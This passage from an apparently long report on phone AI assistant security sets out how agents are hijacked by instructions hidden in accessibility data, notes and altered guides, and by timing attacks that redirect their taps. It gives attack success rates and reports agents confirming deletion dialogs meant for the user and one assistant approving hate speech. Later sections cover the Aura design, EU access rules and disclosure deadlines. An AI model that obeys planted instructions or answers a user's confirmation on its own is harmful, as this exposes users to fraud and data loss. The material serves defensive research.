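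- Four agents put text from the model into a command on the computer without making it safe first, so words on a phone screen could start a program on the computer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, raising the contrast of screenshots to expose faint text and sending screenshots without saving them to a file. They consider the corners a hardware problem with no complete software solution, but software could black out the corners before the model receives the screenshot.

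### Instructions in accessibility data

The accessibility data for a screen can also include text that the screen does not show. Deivasigamani and colleagues built an app that displayed harmless text and put a hostile instruction only in this data. The accessibility data was one of nine routes they tested. The others were notifications, windows drawn over the same app or a different one, web pages, calendar entries, notes, contacts, and a stored guide that tells the agent how to use an app.

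For eight routes, the attacker's goal was to make the agent leave the user's task, open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the software version) and include it in its answer. This is harmless in itself, but it shows that the agent followed the attacker's instruction into another app. Attacks that changed the stored guide had other goals, such as sending out private information.

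The researchers tested two agents, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two models that anyone can download, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. They read each trial's logs to see whether the agent had adopted the instruction, acted on it, and completed the attack. The table shows each agent's rates, averaged across all the routes tested on it.

| Agent and model | Adopted the instruction | Acted on it | Completed the attack |
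|---|---|---|---|
| MobileRun, Gemma | 92.2% | 88.9% | 82.2% |
| MobileRun, Qwen | 57.8% | 56.1% | 54.4% |
| Mobile-Use, Gemma | 85.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use, Qwen | 32.5% | 27.5% | 15.0% |

The choice of model made a large difference. The effect of the choice of agent is harder to judge because MobileRun's average includes set-ups without screenshots and the stored guide, which Mobile-Use does not have. A closer comparison uses only the eight routes the two agents share and the MobileRun set-up that plans ahead and sees screenshots. With Qwen, the attack succeeded in 18 of 40 trials on MobileRun and 6 of 40 on Mobile-Use. With Gemma, the order reversed, with 23 successes on MobileRun and 30 on Mobile-Use. Dividing the work among several cooperating parts, as Mobile-Use does, therefore did not protect against the attack by itself.

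Attacks using hidden accessibility text succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on MobileRun with Gemma and 13 of 20 with Qwen. A screenshot could help the agent notice that such text isn't visible on screen. Across all attack routes, adding screenshots lowered the average attack success rate with Gemma from 89% to 62% when MobileRun planned ahead, but raised it from 85% to 90% when MobileRun acted directly. A model that receives both sources will not necessarily compare them. Ordinary code could compare them and discard text that appears only in the accessibility data, but this would also remove labels that blind users' software relies on and that help an agent identify unlabelled icons.

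The altered guide was the most successful attack and worked in all 20 trials, but it requires an attacker to first change a file that the agent trusts, which is harder than sending a message. Among the easier attacks, text in the material the user had asked about, such as a note or a web page, generally worked better than a window from an unrelated app.

Each setting had only five trials, and the researchers warn that earlier runs may have left traces, such as an open settings page, that made later attacks easier. The overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

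### A misdirected tap, second by second

Attacks with hidden text try to change what the model decides, whereas Qian and colleagues changed the screen while the model was deciding. The example below follows one case of the check-to-use gap, using their average timings for AutoGLM, the fastest of the five agents they timed. On average, AutoGLM took its screenshot 0.42 seconds after the malicious app opened and tapped 4.18 seconds later. The example assumes a moment for the screen change, since any time between the screenshot and the tap would work.

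| Time | What happens | What a safeguard would find |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | The user installs a notes app | A malware scanner finds no harmful code |
| 0.00 s | The agent opens the notes app | The user asked for this app |
| 0.42 s | The agent captures the screen | A filter for hostile text finds an ordinary notes page |
| 0.42–4.60 s | The model decides to tap "New note" | A check of the plan finds that it matches the request |
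| 2.00 s | The notes app brings a shopping app to the front | Android allows one app to open another |
| 4.60 s | The tap lands on "Purchase" | Android finds that the agent may send taps |
| Next screenshot | The agent sees the wrong app and goes back | The agent finds the mistake after the purchase |

None of the safeguards in the table checks at 4.60 seconds whether the button under the tap is the one the model selected, although each gives a correct answer. Longer safety reasoning would worsen the problem by giving the screen more time to change.

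Attacks that misdirected a single tap succeeded every time on all six agents. The researchers also tried 15 tasks, some of which needed several taps. The tasks included sending a text message, installing an app and sharing a photo. The researchers could make every agent do at least ten of them, and two agents do all 15. Longer attacks relied on the agent going back to the notes app, which could then misdirect the next tap. Agents often did this when they detected that they were in the wrong app. Three agents always returned by themselves in a way that let the attack continue, while two others did so 45.7% of the time.

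The conditions favoured the attacker. The user had to ask the agent to use the malicious app, and the researchers had measured button positions and the agent's timing in advance. They also chose target apps that stay on the same page when the user leaves and comes back. But the app needed no dangerous permissions, and none of the 67 scanners on the website VirusTotal flagged it.

A confirmation dialog gives the agent another chance to notice the problem. When a dialog unexpectedly asked whether to delete all selected files, the agents agreed in only 1 of 60 trials. After the malicious app first displayed a message that storage was full and needed cleaning, they agreed in 34 of 60, ranging from 3 in 10 for two of the agents to 10 in 10 for AutoGLM. The dialog failed because the agent was answering a question meant for the user. A dialog that only a person can answer, such as one that requires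 a fingerprint, would not have this weakness.

Telling an agent to stay within certain apps also backfired. The agent treated the opening of the shopping app as an error and went straight back to the notes app, where its next tap could be misdirected too. Android's strict policy for virtual displays instead prevents unlisted apps from opening on them.

A useful check has to come immediately before the tap and compare the current screen with the one the model saw. Wu and colleagues gave Mobile-Agent-v2 a check of this kind, a second look at the screen, which may be why their pop-ups stopped working. There is still a short gap between the look and the tap. Android could remove most of the remaining risk by letting an assistant name the intended app with each tap and discarding the tap if a different app is in front. Detecting a change within the same app would need a finer check, such as one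 that names the button.

### How far the results apply to phone makers' assistants

Of these findings, the check-to-use gap is the most likely to apply to a phone maker's assistant. It depends on Android delivering taps by position and on the model needing seconds to decide. Both are true of Doubao, in which DARKNAVY found the same gap. A phone maker's assistant would probably still be harder to attack, because the maker can control which apps may open or draw on the assistant's display.

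By contrast, the attacks on screenshot files and computer commands depend on a debugging connection that built-in assistants do not use. Zhang and colleagues say that phone makers' assistants need separate analysis. Faint text could still work wherever an app can draw on the screen that the assistant captures. The corner trick would probably fail if the assistant looked only at a virtual display that a malicious app could not draw on.

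Success rates for hidden instructions carry over least well to commercial assistants. In Mobile-Use, changing the model from Gemma to Qwen reduced the rate from 75% to 15%, and a phone maker may use a stronger model with filters on its servers. But the researchers used fairly blunt instructions, one of which threatened a penalty for disobedience, and did not adapt them to get past a defence, as SafeBreach did with Gemini. A commercial assistant might therefore resist these instructions but follow better-designed ones.

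An agent's permissions affect how much harm a successful attack does more than how often attacks succeed. A built-in assistant can often do more than an accessibility app, so a successful attack on it may harm the user more. Agents A and B also had flaws involving links and logs that the open-source agents lacked. Good results on an open-source agent are therefore weak evidence that a phone maker's product is safe.

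### Aura, a design that separates planning from acting

Individual fixes leave the assistant with one model that reads everything and can press anything. Zou and colleagues argue that this arrangement is the underlying problem and propose Aura, a redesign of the phone's operating system around AI agents. It has three main parts. A System Agent interprets the request and makes a plan but cannot operate other companies' apps. Each app has its own App Agent, which acts only within that app. A protected part of the operating system, the Agent Kernel, checks everything passed between these agents.

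A pizza order in Aura would go through these steps:

1. The System Agent turns the user's request into a plan and selects the pizza company's agent.
2. The kernel checks that agent's digital identity card. A central registry has signed the card, which identifies the developer, the app's code and the user's account. A fake app with a copied icon would have no valid card.
3. The kernel checks the permissions the task needs against the maximum listed on the card. In the paper's notation, the request *P*<sub>req</sub> must lie within the limit *S*<sub>max</sub>. A calculator whose card does not mention contacts can never read them, whatever a model asks for.
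4. The pizza agent returns the restaurant, the dish and the price. The kernel labels this information untrusted because it came from outside, and anything the system works out from it gets the same label.
5. Payment is on a list of high-risk actions, so the kernel stops before it. If untrusted information would go into the payment, the user must approve it.
6. Another language model compares the action with the original request, and either lets it through or asks the user.

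The labels in step 4 would catch a false account number copied from an email into a payment form, while a filter for hostile commands would miss it. Aura also prevents taps from landing in the wrong app, because its agents call functions by name instead of tapping a position on the screen.

Some of Aura's other protections are weaker. The kernel labels outside text and tells the model not to obey it, but Ye and colleagues found that a change of writing style could defeat this approach. The check in step 6 relies on a model that can be wrong. An optional faster mode lets an action proceed while the check runs if the same type of action has already passed in that session. A warning may therefore arrive after a payment has been made, the same problem as the agent's late discovery of the shopping app.

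### What the comparison with Doubao measured

The test tasks came from *MobileSafetyBench* (2024), which measures how helpfully and safely phone agents behave. It runs them on emulators, which are software copies of Android phones, and scores them automatically from the emulator's records. The full set has 250 tasks, including 50 with hidden instructions, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Zou and colleagues used 80 of them, 35 ordinary and 45 high-risk. They ran Aura with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and compared it with both versions of Doubao.

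| Measure | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| High-risk tasks with a harmful result | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| Average time per ordinary task | 441 s | 513 s | 69 s |

The paper puts the success rate of attacks on Doubao at about 40% in the abstract and over 50% in the introduction. Its table supports the lower figure. The higher figure may exclude the ten tasks with hidden instructions, none of which succeeded against Doubao. Without them, the rate would be 54% for the Standard version and 51% for Pro. If the introduction does exclude them, it compares Doubao's rate on 35 tasks with Aura's 4.4% on all 45.

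Doubao failed none of those ten tasks, so Aura could not have done better on them, and the whole difference between the two comes from the other 35. These test judgement about ethics, private information, bias and offensive content. In one, the user asked for a comment on a post that turned out to contain hate speech, and Doubao posted an approving comment. "Attack success" in this comparison therefore mostly means that the assistant failed to refuse or adjust a harmful request. The result is weak evidence about whether Aura's identity cards and labels would stop an outside attacker.

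The two systems also ran in different test environments. Aura ran on a simulated phone, where its agents called functions that the researchers had written for the experiment. Doubao was a finished product that had to navigate app screens. It could fail because a list of Bluetooth devices moved, a problem Aura never faced. Aura's higher completion rate and much shorter times partly reflect its easier environment. The benchmark's automatic scoring depends on emulators, so it would not have worked on a Doubao phone without changes.

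Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in harmful results. If the 45 tasks are treated as a random sample, the true rate would be roughly 1 to 15% for Aura and 29 to 57% for Doubao Standard. The choice of model is a more plausible explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash might have refused many of the harmful requests even without Aura. A fair test would run the same model on the same simulated phone with and without the kernel, then switch off one protection at a time. Zou and colleagues report no such test.

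Aura failed twice on ordinary tasks. In one case, the System Agent misread a sign of success and kept calling the same function until it ran out of time. In the other, the model that checks actions blocked a harmless one. A stricter checker would probably block more harmless actions.

Research on a different kind of agent supports the general idea. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, which run on the user's own machine and can add new skills written by strangers. All four gave the model trusted and untrusted text together. Their file access controls also ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text, so no layer with higher privileges could stop a misled agent. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating system techniques could fix many of the flaws, but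 that some abilities of these agents remain insecure by design.

The case for separating planning from acting is therefore stronger than the evidence for Aura itself. A phone maker could adopt the identity check and the stop before payments now. The complete system would require a registry that decides which agents may run, and app developers would have to build agents for their apps.

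## Who may be given system-level access

Whoever ran a registry like Aura's would decide which companies could offer a capable assistant. On Android, Google and the phone makers already have much of that power, because they choose which signing certificates receive the strongest permissions. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same level of access as Gemini. In China in December 2025, ByteDance had obtained the permissions it needed from a phone maker, but other companies blocked its assistant from working with their apps. In both disputes, companies made security arguments that also suited their business.

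### The European order to open Android

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that places extra duties on the largest technology companies, called gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating system features its own services use. It also lets the gatekeeper protect the system's integrity with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. A company that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*.

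The European Commission issued draft measures for Android in April 2026 and adopted the final ones on 16 July. Its guide to the decision, *Alphabet specification proceedings*, lists eleven features. For five of them, Google may require a rival to obtain a certificate first.

| Feature | What a rival assistant gets | May Google require a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Opens on top of whatever the user is doing | No |
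| Always-on wake word | Starts by voice, even with the screen off | No |
| Central store of app data | Searches data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Makes suggestions unprompted, using the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Ambient data | Live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured app access | Calls functions in other apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps | Yes |
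| Screen automation | Operates other apps in the background | Yes |
| System integration | Changes settings such as brightness and Bluetooth | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Uses models such as Gemini Nano on the same terms as Google | No |
| The rival's own on-device models | Runs them with the same access to hardware as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keeps working when the user is not looking at it | No |

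Most of the features that let an assistant act on the phone are in the certified group, which fits the evidence on how much harm a hijacked assistant can do. The rule for ambient data is harder to explain. A live view of the screen can include bank balances and verification codes, yet an assistant that only watches needs just the user's consent, on the same terms that apply to Google, and no certificate. Google may ask for a certificate for context-aware intelligence, which also covers the contents of the screen.

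Google must provide all eleven features free of charge, including on Android phones from other makers. It may not reserve them for the phone's default assistant or put rivals' users through unnecessary steps. When Gemini gains a new ability within one of the features, rivals must get it at the same time.

The changes are due in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

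### Who issues the certificates

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start taking applications. Each applicant should have an answer within four weeks. The Commission says independent third parties as well as Google will certify assistants, and that Google may not add commercial conditions.

Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate, and appoints the body that hears appeals, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis that cites the decision paragraph by paragraph. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause users immediate harm. The decision does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

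Quickly suspending a malicious assistant could protect many people. It is less clear whether the power to suspend also covers a legitimate assistant with an unfixed flaw, such as the one that let SafeBreach's messages control Gemini. If it does, Google could switch off a competitor's assistant for the kind of flaw Gemini has had.

The criteria are also vague. An applicant may have to show that its assistant has advanced reasoning capabilities and is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". It may also have to show that it keeps up with new vulnerabilities and has policies for monitoring how well its assistant resists attack. Google has to turn these phrases into tests. A company could meet the last two criteria with good documentation and still ship an assistant that follows an attacker's instructions in a calendar invitation.

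*Keeping the Gate* points out that the five certified features are almost exactly the ones a rival needs most. It also finds the scheme hard to reconcile with the Commission's 2025 decision on how iPhones connect to other companies' devices. In that decision, the Commission refused to let Apple choose who benefits and called trust a subjective judgement that outsiders cannot verify. The analysis suggests that the Commission now sees AI agents as a different kind of risk from headphones or watches. That view would be reasonable, because text can easily redirect an agent, but the Commission had not yet published its full reasoning when the analysis appeared.

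*The DMA Compliance Trap*, published in April 2026 by the free-market think tank EPICENTER, proposes a different arrangement. All assistants would get ordinary app-level access, and deep access would depend on certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The requirements would then come from a public law instead of a competitor. They would also be more general, since that law covers everything from operating systems to connected toys.

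### The security case against opening up

Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android". Google also argues that Android is already open, according to Anews' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026). The Commission disagrees, and describes screen automation as reserved for Google's own services. According to Google's documentation, assistants preinstalled by a phone maker can use it too. On either account, an assistant that the user installs from an app store cannot use it.

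Apple made a much fuller case, although the order does not apply to it. In its 13 May response to the Commission's consultation, Apple (2026) argued that only the operating system can enforce limits on every app. If an attacker takes over an app that can press buttons in other apps, the sandbox no longer contains the damage. Encryption does not help either, because the app reads the data after the phone has decrypted it.

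Apple then argued that asking the user is a poor substitute for such limits. It cited a survey of 205 people who granted permissions to AI agents. None chose appropriate permissions for every type of data, and 90% granted too much. When an agent falsely described data as necessary, 78.2% went along with it. Apple added that a user's consent cannot cover harm to other people, such as the contacts whose messages are on the phone. It compared relying on consent to letting each driver decide whether a car should have brakes.

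The April draft opened the features to "all apps" and required any vetting to be independent and to apply equally to Google. In its response, Apple objected that a simple game could request control of other apps. The July decision addresses much of that objection for the five certified features by giving Google more control over its rivals. Apple had also wanted operating system makers to have more control.

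Apple drew too broad a conclusion from its evidence on prompt injection. It cited a test in which all 13 leading models followed instructions hidden in ordinary content such as emails and documents. That result is a reason to limit every assistant, including Siri and Gemini, but it doesn't show that an assistant is safer when the operating system's owner makes it. The best-documented attacks on a live phone assistant were on Gemini, which is made by Google, the owner of Android.

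However, adding assistants increases the risk. Suppose a phone has *n* assistants that all read the user's messages, and a hostile message succeeds against each with probability *p*. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that the message succeeds against at least one assistant is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2%, that chance is 2% with one assistant and about 5.9% with three. The order lets a user replace Gemini with a more resistant assistant, which lowers the risk, but it also lets a user give three assistants full access, which raises it.

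### Apple's Trusted System Agent

Apple's alternative is an intermediary built into the operating system. A rival assistant would send this intermediary requests in ordinary language instead of reading the screen or pressing buttons. For each request, the intermediary would work out which data and actions are needed, withhold the rest, check the proposed action, and ask the user to confirm where appropriate.

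To place the pizza order, a rival would ask the intermediary to repeat the last order. The intermediary would find it in the delivery app, return the dish and the price, and wait for confirmation before paying. The rival would never see the user's address or the rest of the order history. Aura's kernel has a similar role.

The design would protect best against a dishonest assistant. It would protect less well against hidden instructions, because Apple describes the intermediary as "AI-native". If a language model inside it reads the restaurant's message to customers, that message could mislead the model, and the intermediary has more privileges than any rival assistant. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether ordinary code enforces the confirmation. Rivals would also depend on Apple's model to understand their requests, so a poor intermediary would make every competing assistant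 look worse.

Nobody outside Apple can check these points, because Apple had not built the system. Gruber (2026), a writer sympathetic to Apple, quotes a Financial Times report of 1 July that Apple first proposed the idea in November 2025 and wanted assurances from the EU before starting work. A Commission official told the newspaper that Apple had supplied no concrete proposal, while Apple said its proposal was detailed. Gruber thinks Apple did not want to spend up to two years on a system that the Commission might reject.

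On 8 June, Apple announced it would not release its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) that regulators read the law as requiring it to give any assistant almost unlimited access to the device as soon as Siri AI launched. Apple had offered to launch Siri AI and phase in the Trusted System Agent over 18 months. The Commission treated this as a request for an exemption. According to Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called that "not an option" because other assistants would not have an equal chance of being chosen in the meantime. He also said Apple had failed to develop a solution that met the EU's privacy and security standards.

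Apple did release Siri AI on Macs in the EU. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* objects that Macs already run many outside assistants with few restrictions, which weakens the claim that such assistants are too dangerous to allow alongside Siri. The hijacking of Meta's Muse on a Mac shows that the danger on Macs is real. Apple can fairly reply that it has always restricted phones more than Macs. Still, the difference in Siri AI's availability corresponds more closely to the legal duty to share access than to the danger to users.

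### The Commission's case for sharing access

The Commission's answer to security concerns is that users decide which assistants to install and which features each may use, and that the EU's privacy and cybersecurity laws still apply to every company involved. The Commission also lets Google take its own measures to protect Android, within the limits of Article 6(7), and require certificates for the five sensitive features. Apple's survey evidence is relevant to user choice, because consent alone is weak protection. The privacy and cybersecurity laws help mostly by penalising a company after its assistant has leaked data.

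Its competition argument is that Google can put Gemini in front of the roughly 60% of European mobile users who have an Android phone, and give it abilities that an assistant from the app store can't have. Someone who prefers another company's model would have to give up ordering food by voice or sending a message from another app. On this view, Gemini could keep its users even if its model were worse.

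The think tank Bruegel's working paper *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), written about the draft, supports this reasoning and calls the intervention well targeted. *Keeping the Gate* adds that the features depend on one another. A rival assistant that can hear its wake word but can't read the screen, or can read the screen but can't act, still lacks something Gemini has.

Google's security concerns may still be sincere. A restriction can protect both users and a company's market position, and the Commission has to judge whether a less exclusive one would protect users just as well. Publishing the certification tests and running Gemini through them would make that easier to judge.

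### Appeals and talks since July

Google appealed to the EU's General Court on 29 September. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google asked the court to annul the decision and to grant interim relief while the case continues. An appeal does not automatically suspend such an order, so without that relief Google must keep preparing Android 18. The first deadline that relief could affect is February 2027, when the draft certification terms are due.

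Apple's legal position weakened in July, when the same court rejected its challenge to the Commission's decision to designate it a gatekeeper for iOS (SCL, *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA*, 2026). Apple had sought to avoid the duty to share iOS features.

Talks between Apple and the Commission seemed to improve in the autumn. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* reported on 2 November that both sides called their work constructive, though Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones. According to Heute's *Apple-KI*, the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman considered late March 2027 the best case for a launch.

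### When apps refused the Doubao assistant

ByteDance's assistant on the Doubao phone already had the system-level access that Google's rivals were asking for. Within days of the phone's launch, WeChat, the shopping app Taobao and several banking apps were blocking the assistant or restricting accounts on the phone. People at WeChat told Chinese reporters that WeChat had taken no special action and that its existing security controls had probably been triggered.

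That explanation is plausible, because criminals also operate apps with simulated taps. Apple's submission describes SharkBot, malware that uses Android's accessibility interface to read other apps, intercept verification codes and fill in transfers inside genuine banking apps. The bank's server receives a valid login and a correctly completed form from a familiar phone. Unusual input is one of the few signs that the customer didn't fill in the form, and the Doubao assistant produces the same sign. Shops and game operators also look for automated input, since people use scripts to collect coupons and rewards meant for human customers.

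ByteDance quickly conceded and withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat. On 5 December it also announced limits on using the assistant to collect points and rewards, operate banking and payment apps, and play some games. Automated input most resembles fraud or cheating in these areas.

The companies also had commercial reasons. An assistant that orders from Taobao skips its advertisements and recommendations, and could send the next order to a competitor. Tencent, which owns WeChat, and Alibaba, which owns Taobao, both have their own AI assistants. A fraud control that stops a competitor's assistant serves both security and commercial purposes, much as Google's permissions do.

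### Should the app have to agree?

ByteDance treated the user's consent as enough, but there are good reasons to ask for the app owner's consent too. A bank may have to refund a fraudulent transfer, and a chat contains messages from people who never agreed to have them sent to ByteDance's servers. But if every app owner can refuse, the owner of a dominant app can decide which assistants succeed. Refusals could also shut out disabled people whose software uses the same methods as the assistants.

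Chinese rules on data lean towards requiring the app's agreement, though they were not written for phone assistants. In a 2016 ruling on a dispute between the social network Weibo and the networking app Maimai, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that a company collecting user data through another platform's interface needs permission from both the platform and the user. A revised law against unfair competition, in force since October 2025, forbids companies from obtaining another company's data by getting around its technical protections. An assistant that disguised its taps to get past WeChat's controls could fall under that ban. It is less clear whether the ban covers an assistant that openly reads a screen its user is entitled to see.

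Under the European decision, whose consent is needed depends on the feature. Structured app access covers only tasks that both the app and the user have chosen to make available, and the central store of app data works the same way. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. A European bank could therefore refuse to offer functions to assistants and still find an assistant operating its app through screen automation in August 2027. The bank could mark its windows as sensitive to keep them out of screenshots, or block automated input as the Chinese banks did. The Commission's guide doesn't discuss what happens if a large app blocks only some assistants.

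Apps may need a finer choice than simply allowing or blocking an assistant. If Android gave the app the assistant's verified name with each tap, a bank could let a permitted assistant check a balance but still require a fingerprint for a transfer. Apps could misuse the name to favour one company's assistant, which may be one reason Android 17 hides it from apps that offer functions. A label reading only "certified assistant, approved by the user" would give the bank most of what it needs without revealing whose assistant it was.

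### Would certification reduce attacks?

Evidence can answer this question, but none will exist before the first assistants are certified in 2027. Comparing certified assistants with the rest would mislead, because companies with good security are more likely to apply and pass. In a fairer test, researchers who adapt to an assistant's defences would attack it before and after its developer made the changes a certifier demanded. Running the same attacks on Gemini would show whether Google was asking more of its rivals than of itself.

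Certification based on a developer's description of its own policies could be unreliable. Apple's submission cites a Mozilla study that compared the privacy labels of popular apps in Google's store, which developers write themselves, with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in about 80% of them. Certified assistants would also need repeated testing, because a company can change the model on its server the day after its assistant passes.

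The claim that consent protects users is easier to test than Apple's claim for its Trusted System Agent, and Apple's survey is already evidence against relying on consent alone. Once Apple builds the agent, researchers could test Apple's claim by sending the same hostile messages to an assistant that works through the agent and to one with direct access.

Comparing attack rates can't settle the argument about competition. Even if rivals proved exactly as easy to hijack as Gemini, regulators would still have to decide whether a wider choice of assistants justified more places to attack. That decision could draw on market data, such as how many people switch once rivals have equal access, how many applicants Google rejects, and how long applicants wait.

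Outsiders may not see much of this data. The April draft would have required Google to supply publishable versions of five kinds of progress report. According to *Keeping the Gate*, the July decision requires this automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for the other four only if the Commission asks.

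## The rules for reporting a flaw

Certification would test an assistant before it gets access to a phone. After that, users depend largely on outsiders to find and report flaws. Those outsiders have to decide whom to tell, how long to wait and how much to publish. Most of the customs they follow date from before phones had AI assistants, when a flaw was nearly always a coding mistake that a programmer could find and correct.

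### From discovery to publication

Two international standards describe the vendor's side of coordinated disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 deals with the outside world: how a vendor receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 deals with the work inside the company, from checking a report to releasing a fix. Neither sets a deadline. A typical case has seven steps:

1. **Report.** The researcher sends the vendor's security team a description of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it.
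2. **Acknowledgement.** The vendor confirms receipt and opens a case.
3. **Reproduction.** Staff repeat the attack and work out which versions it affects.
4. **Severity rating.** Many vendors use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker reaches the flaw, what the user has to do and how much harm follows.
5. **Fix.** Programmers change the software, and the vendor sends out an update.
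6. **CVE identifier.** An organisation that the CVE programme has authorised gives the flaw its public number. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung can number flaws in their own products.
7. **Advisory.** The vendor announces the flaw and the update, and the researcher publishes a fuller account then or later.

If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects several companies' products, the researcher can turn to a coordinator. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which finds the right contacts, passes the report on and tries to get everyone to agree on a publication date. Its normal policy is to publish 45 days after the first report, with or without a fix. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directs federal agencies to set up a clearinghouse that would also validate flaws found by AI and coordinate the distribution of patches.

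Attacks on language models can be hard to reproduce. An ordinary bug usually behaves the same way each time on a given version, but a hidden instruction may work only occasionally. If an attack works once in fifty attempts on average, a vendor that tries it ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it work, and would need 149 tries for a 95% chance. A useful report therefore includes the exact wording, the number of attempts and successes, the date and the model version. Without these, a vendor can honestly reply that it couldn't reproduce the problem.

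Vendors often skip the last two steps. When a vendor fixes a flaw by changing a filter on its server, users have nothing to install, so the vendor may see no need for a CVE identifier or an advisory. Users then never learn that the assistant was open to attack.

### How the deadlines changed in 2026

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, made the 90-day deadline popular. Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. Vendors did much better with a deadline. By July 2025, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws with no patch available.

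On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its *90+30 policy*. Under that policy, if a vendor patched a flaw 47 days after the report, Project Zero published the details on day 77, to give users a month to install the update. It now publishes details a fixed number of days after the report, regardless of what the vendor has done. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) calls this "Full X", where X is the number of days, which will fall in two stages.

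| Who reports the flaw | Period | When details come out |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Until 12 November 2026 | Day 90, or 30 days after a patch that arrives in time |
| Project Zero | From 13 November 2026 | Day 90 |
| Project Zero | From 2 February 2027 | Day 60 |
| Project Zero | From 3 January 2028 | Day 30 |
| Anthropic | Reports made until the end of 2026 | Day 90 |
| Anthropic | Reports made from 1 January 2027 | Day 30 for high and critical severity, day 45 for the rest |
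| CERT/CC | Standing policy | Day 45 |

Project Zero and Anthropic both use a seven-day deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Project Zero's new rule is sometimes more lenient than its old one. A flaw that a vendor patches on day 10 used to become public on day 40, but now stays private until day 90 unless the vendor asks for earlier publication.

Anthropic is on the list because it uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software. Under its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic will also aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, and will hold back full technical details for 30 days after a patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that these times apply to flaws Anthropic reports, and generally not to flaws that others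 report to Anthropic. The policy therefore makes no commitment to someone who finds a way to trick an assistant built on Claude.

Both organisations' main reason is that keeping a flaw secret for 90 days made sense when the person who found it was probably the only one who knew of it. Anthropic now sees more cases of two parties finding the same flaw. Attackers also learn from patches. Silvanovich recommends assuming that they can exploit a flaw as soon as the fix is out, in which case keeping the details secret for another month protects nobody. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and no longer has time to negotiate over each one.

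Whether vendors can keep up depends on whether AI speeds up the repair of flaws as much as their discovery. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program following ‘significant rise’* gives evidence on both sides. Microsoft fixed 79 flaws in its March 2026 monthly update and 966 in September's, so a rich vendor can greatly increase its output. But when 1Password researchers tested AI-written patches, 49.3% left at least one way to exploit the flaw, and only 26% were clean. The patches improved when the models had more background on the software.

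Small projects have no such resources. The researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that maintainers will "burn out and give up" in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*. But Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys says the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not displace a process built on people and trust. Similarly, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI lets a project's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

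Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the team's reports, allows a rough test of how phone makers would cope. By 3 November 2026, vendors had closed 57 of the reports on that year's list. Sorting them by the number of days each took gives these totals:

| Maker | Closed reports | Within 90 days | Within 60 | Within 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 11 | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Samsung (phones) | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
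| Google (Pixel) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Microsoft (Windows) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All vendors on the list | 57 | 54 | 36 | 19 |

If vendors kept fixing flaws at this year's pace, two-thirds of the flaws would become public without a fix under the 30-day rule. This estimate is crude because vendors were working to a 90-day deadline and had little reason to finish early, and because the totals leave out 50 reports that were still open. Six of those were overdue, including five in Google's own Android or Pixel software. The two oldest had been open for 231 days.

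### Do short deadlines suit assistants?

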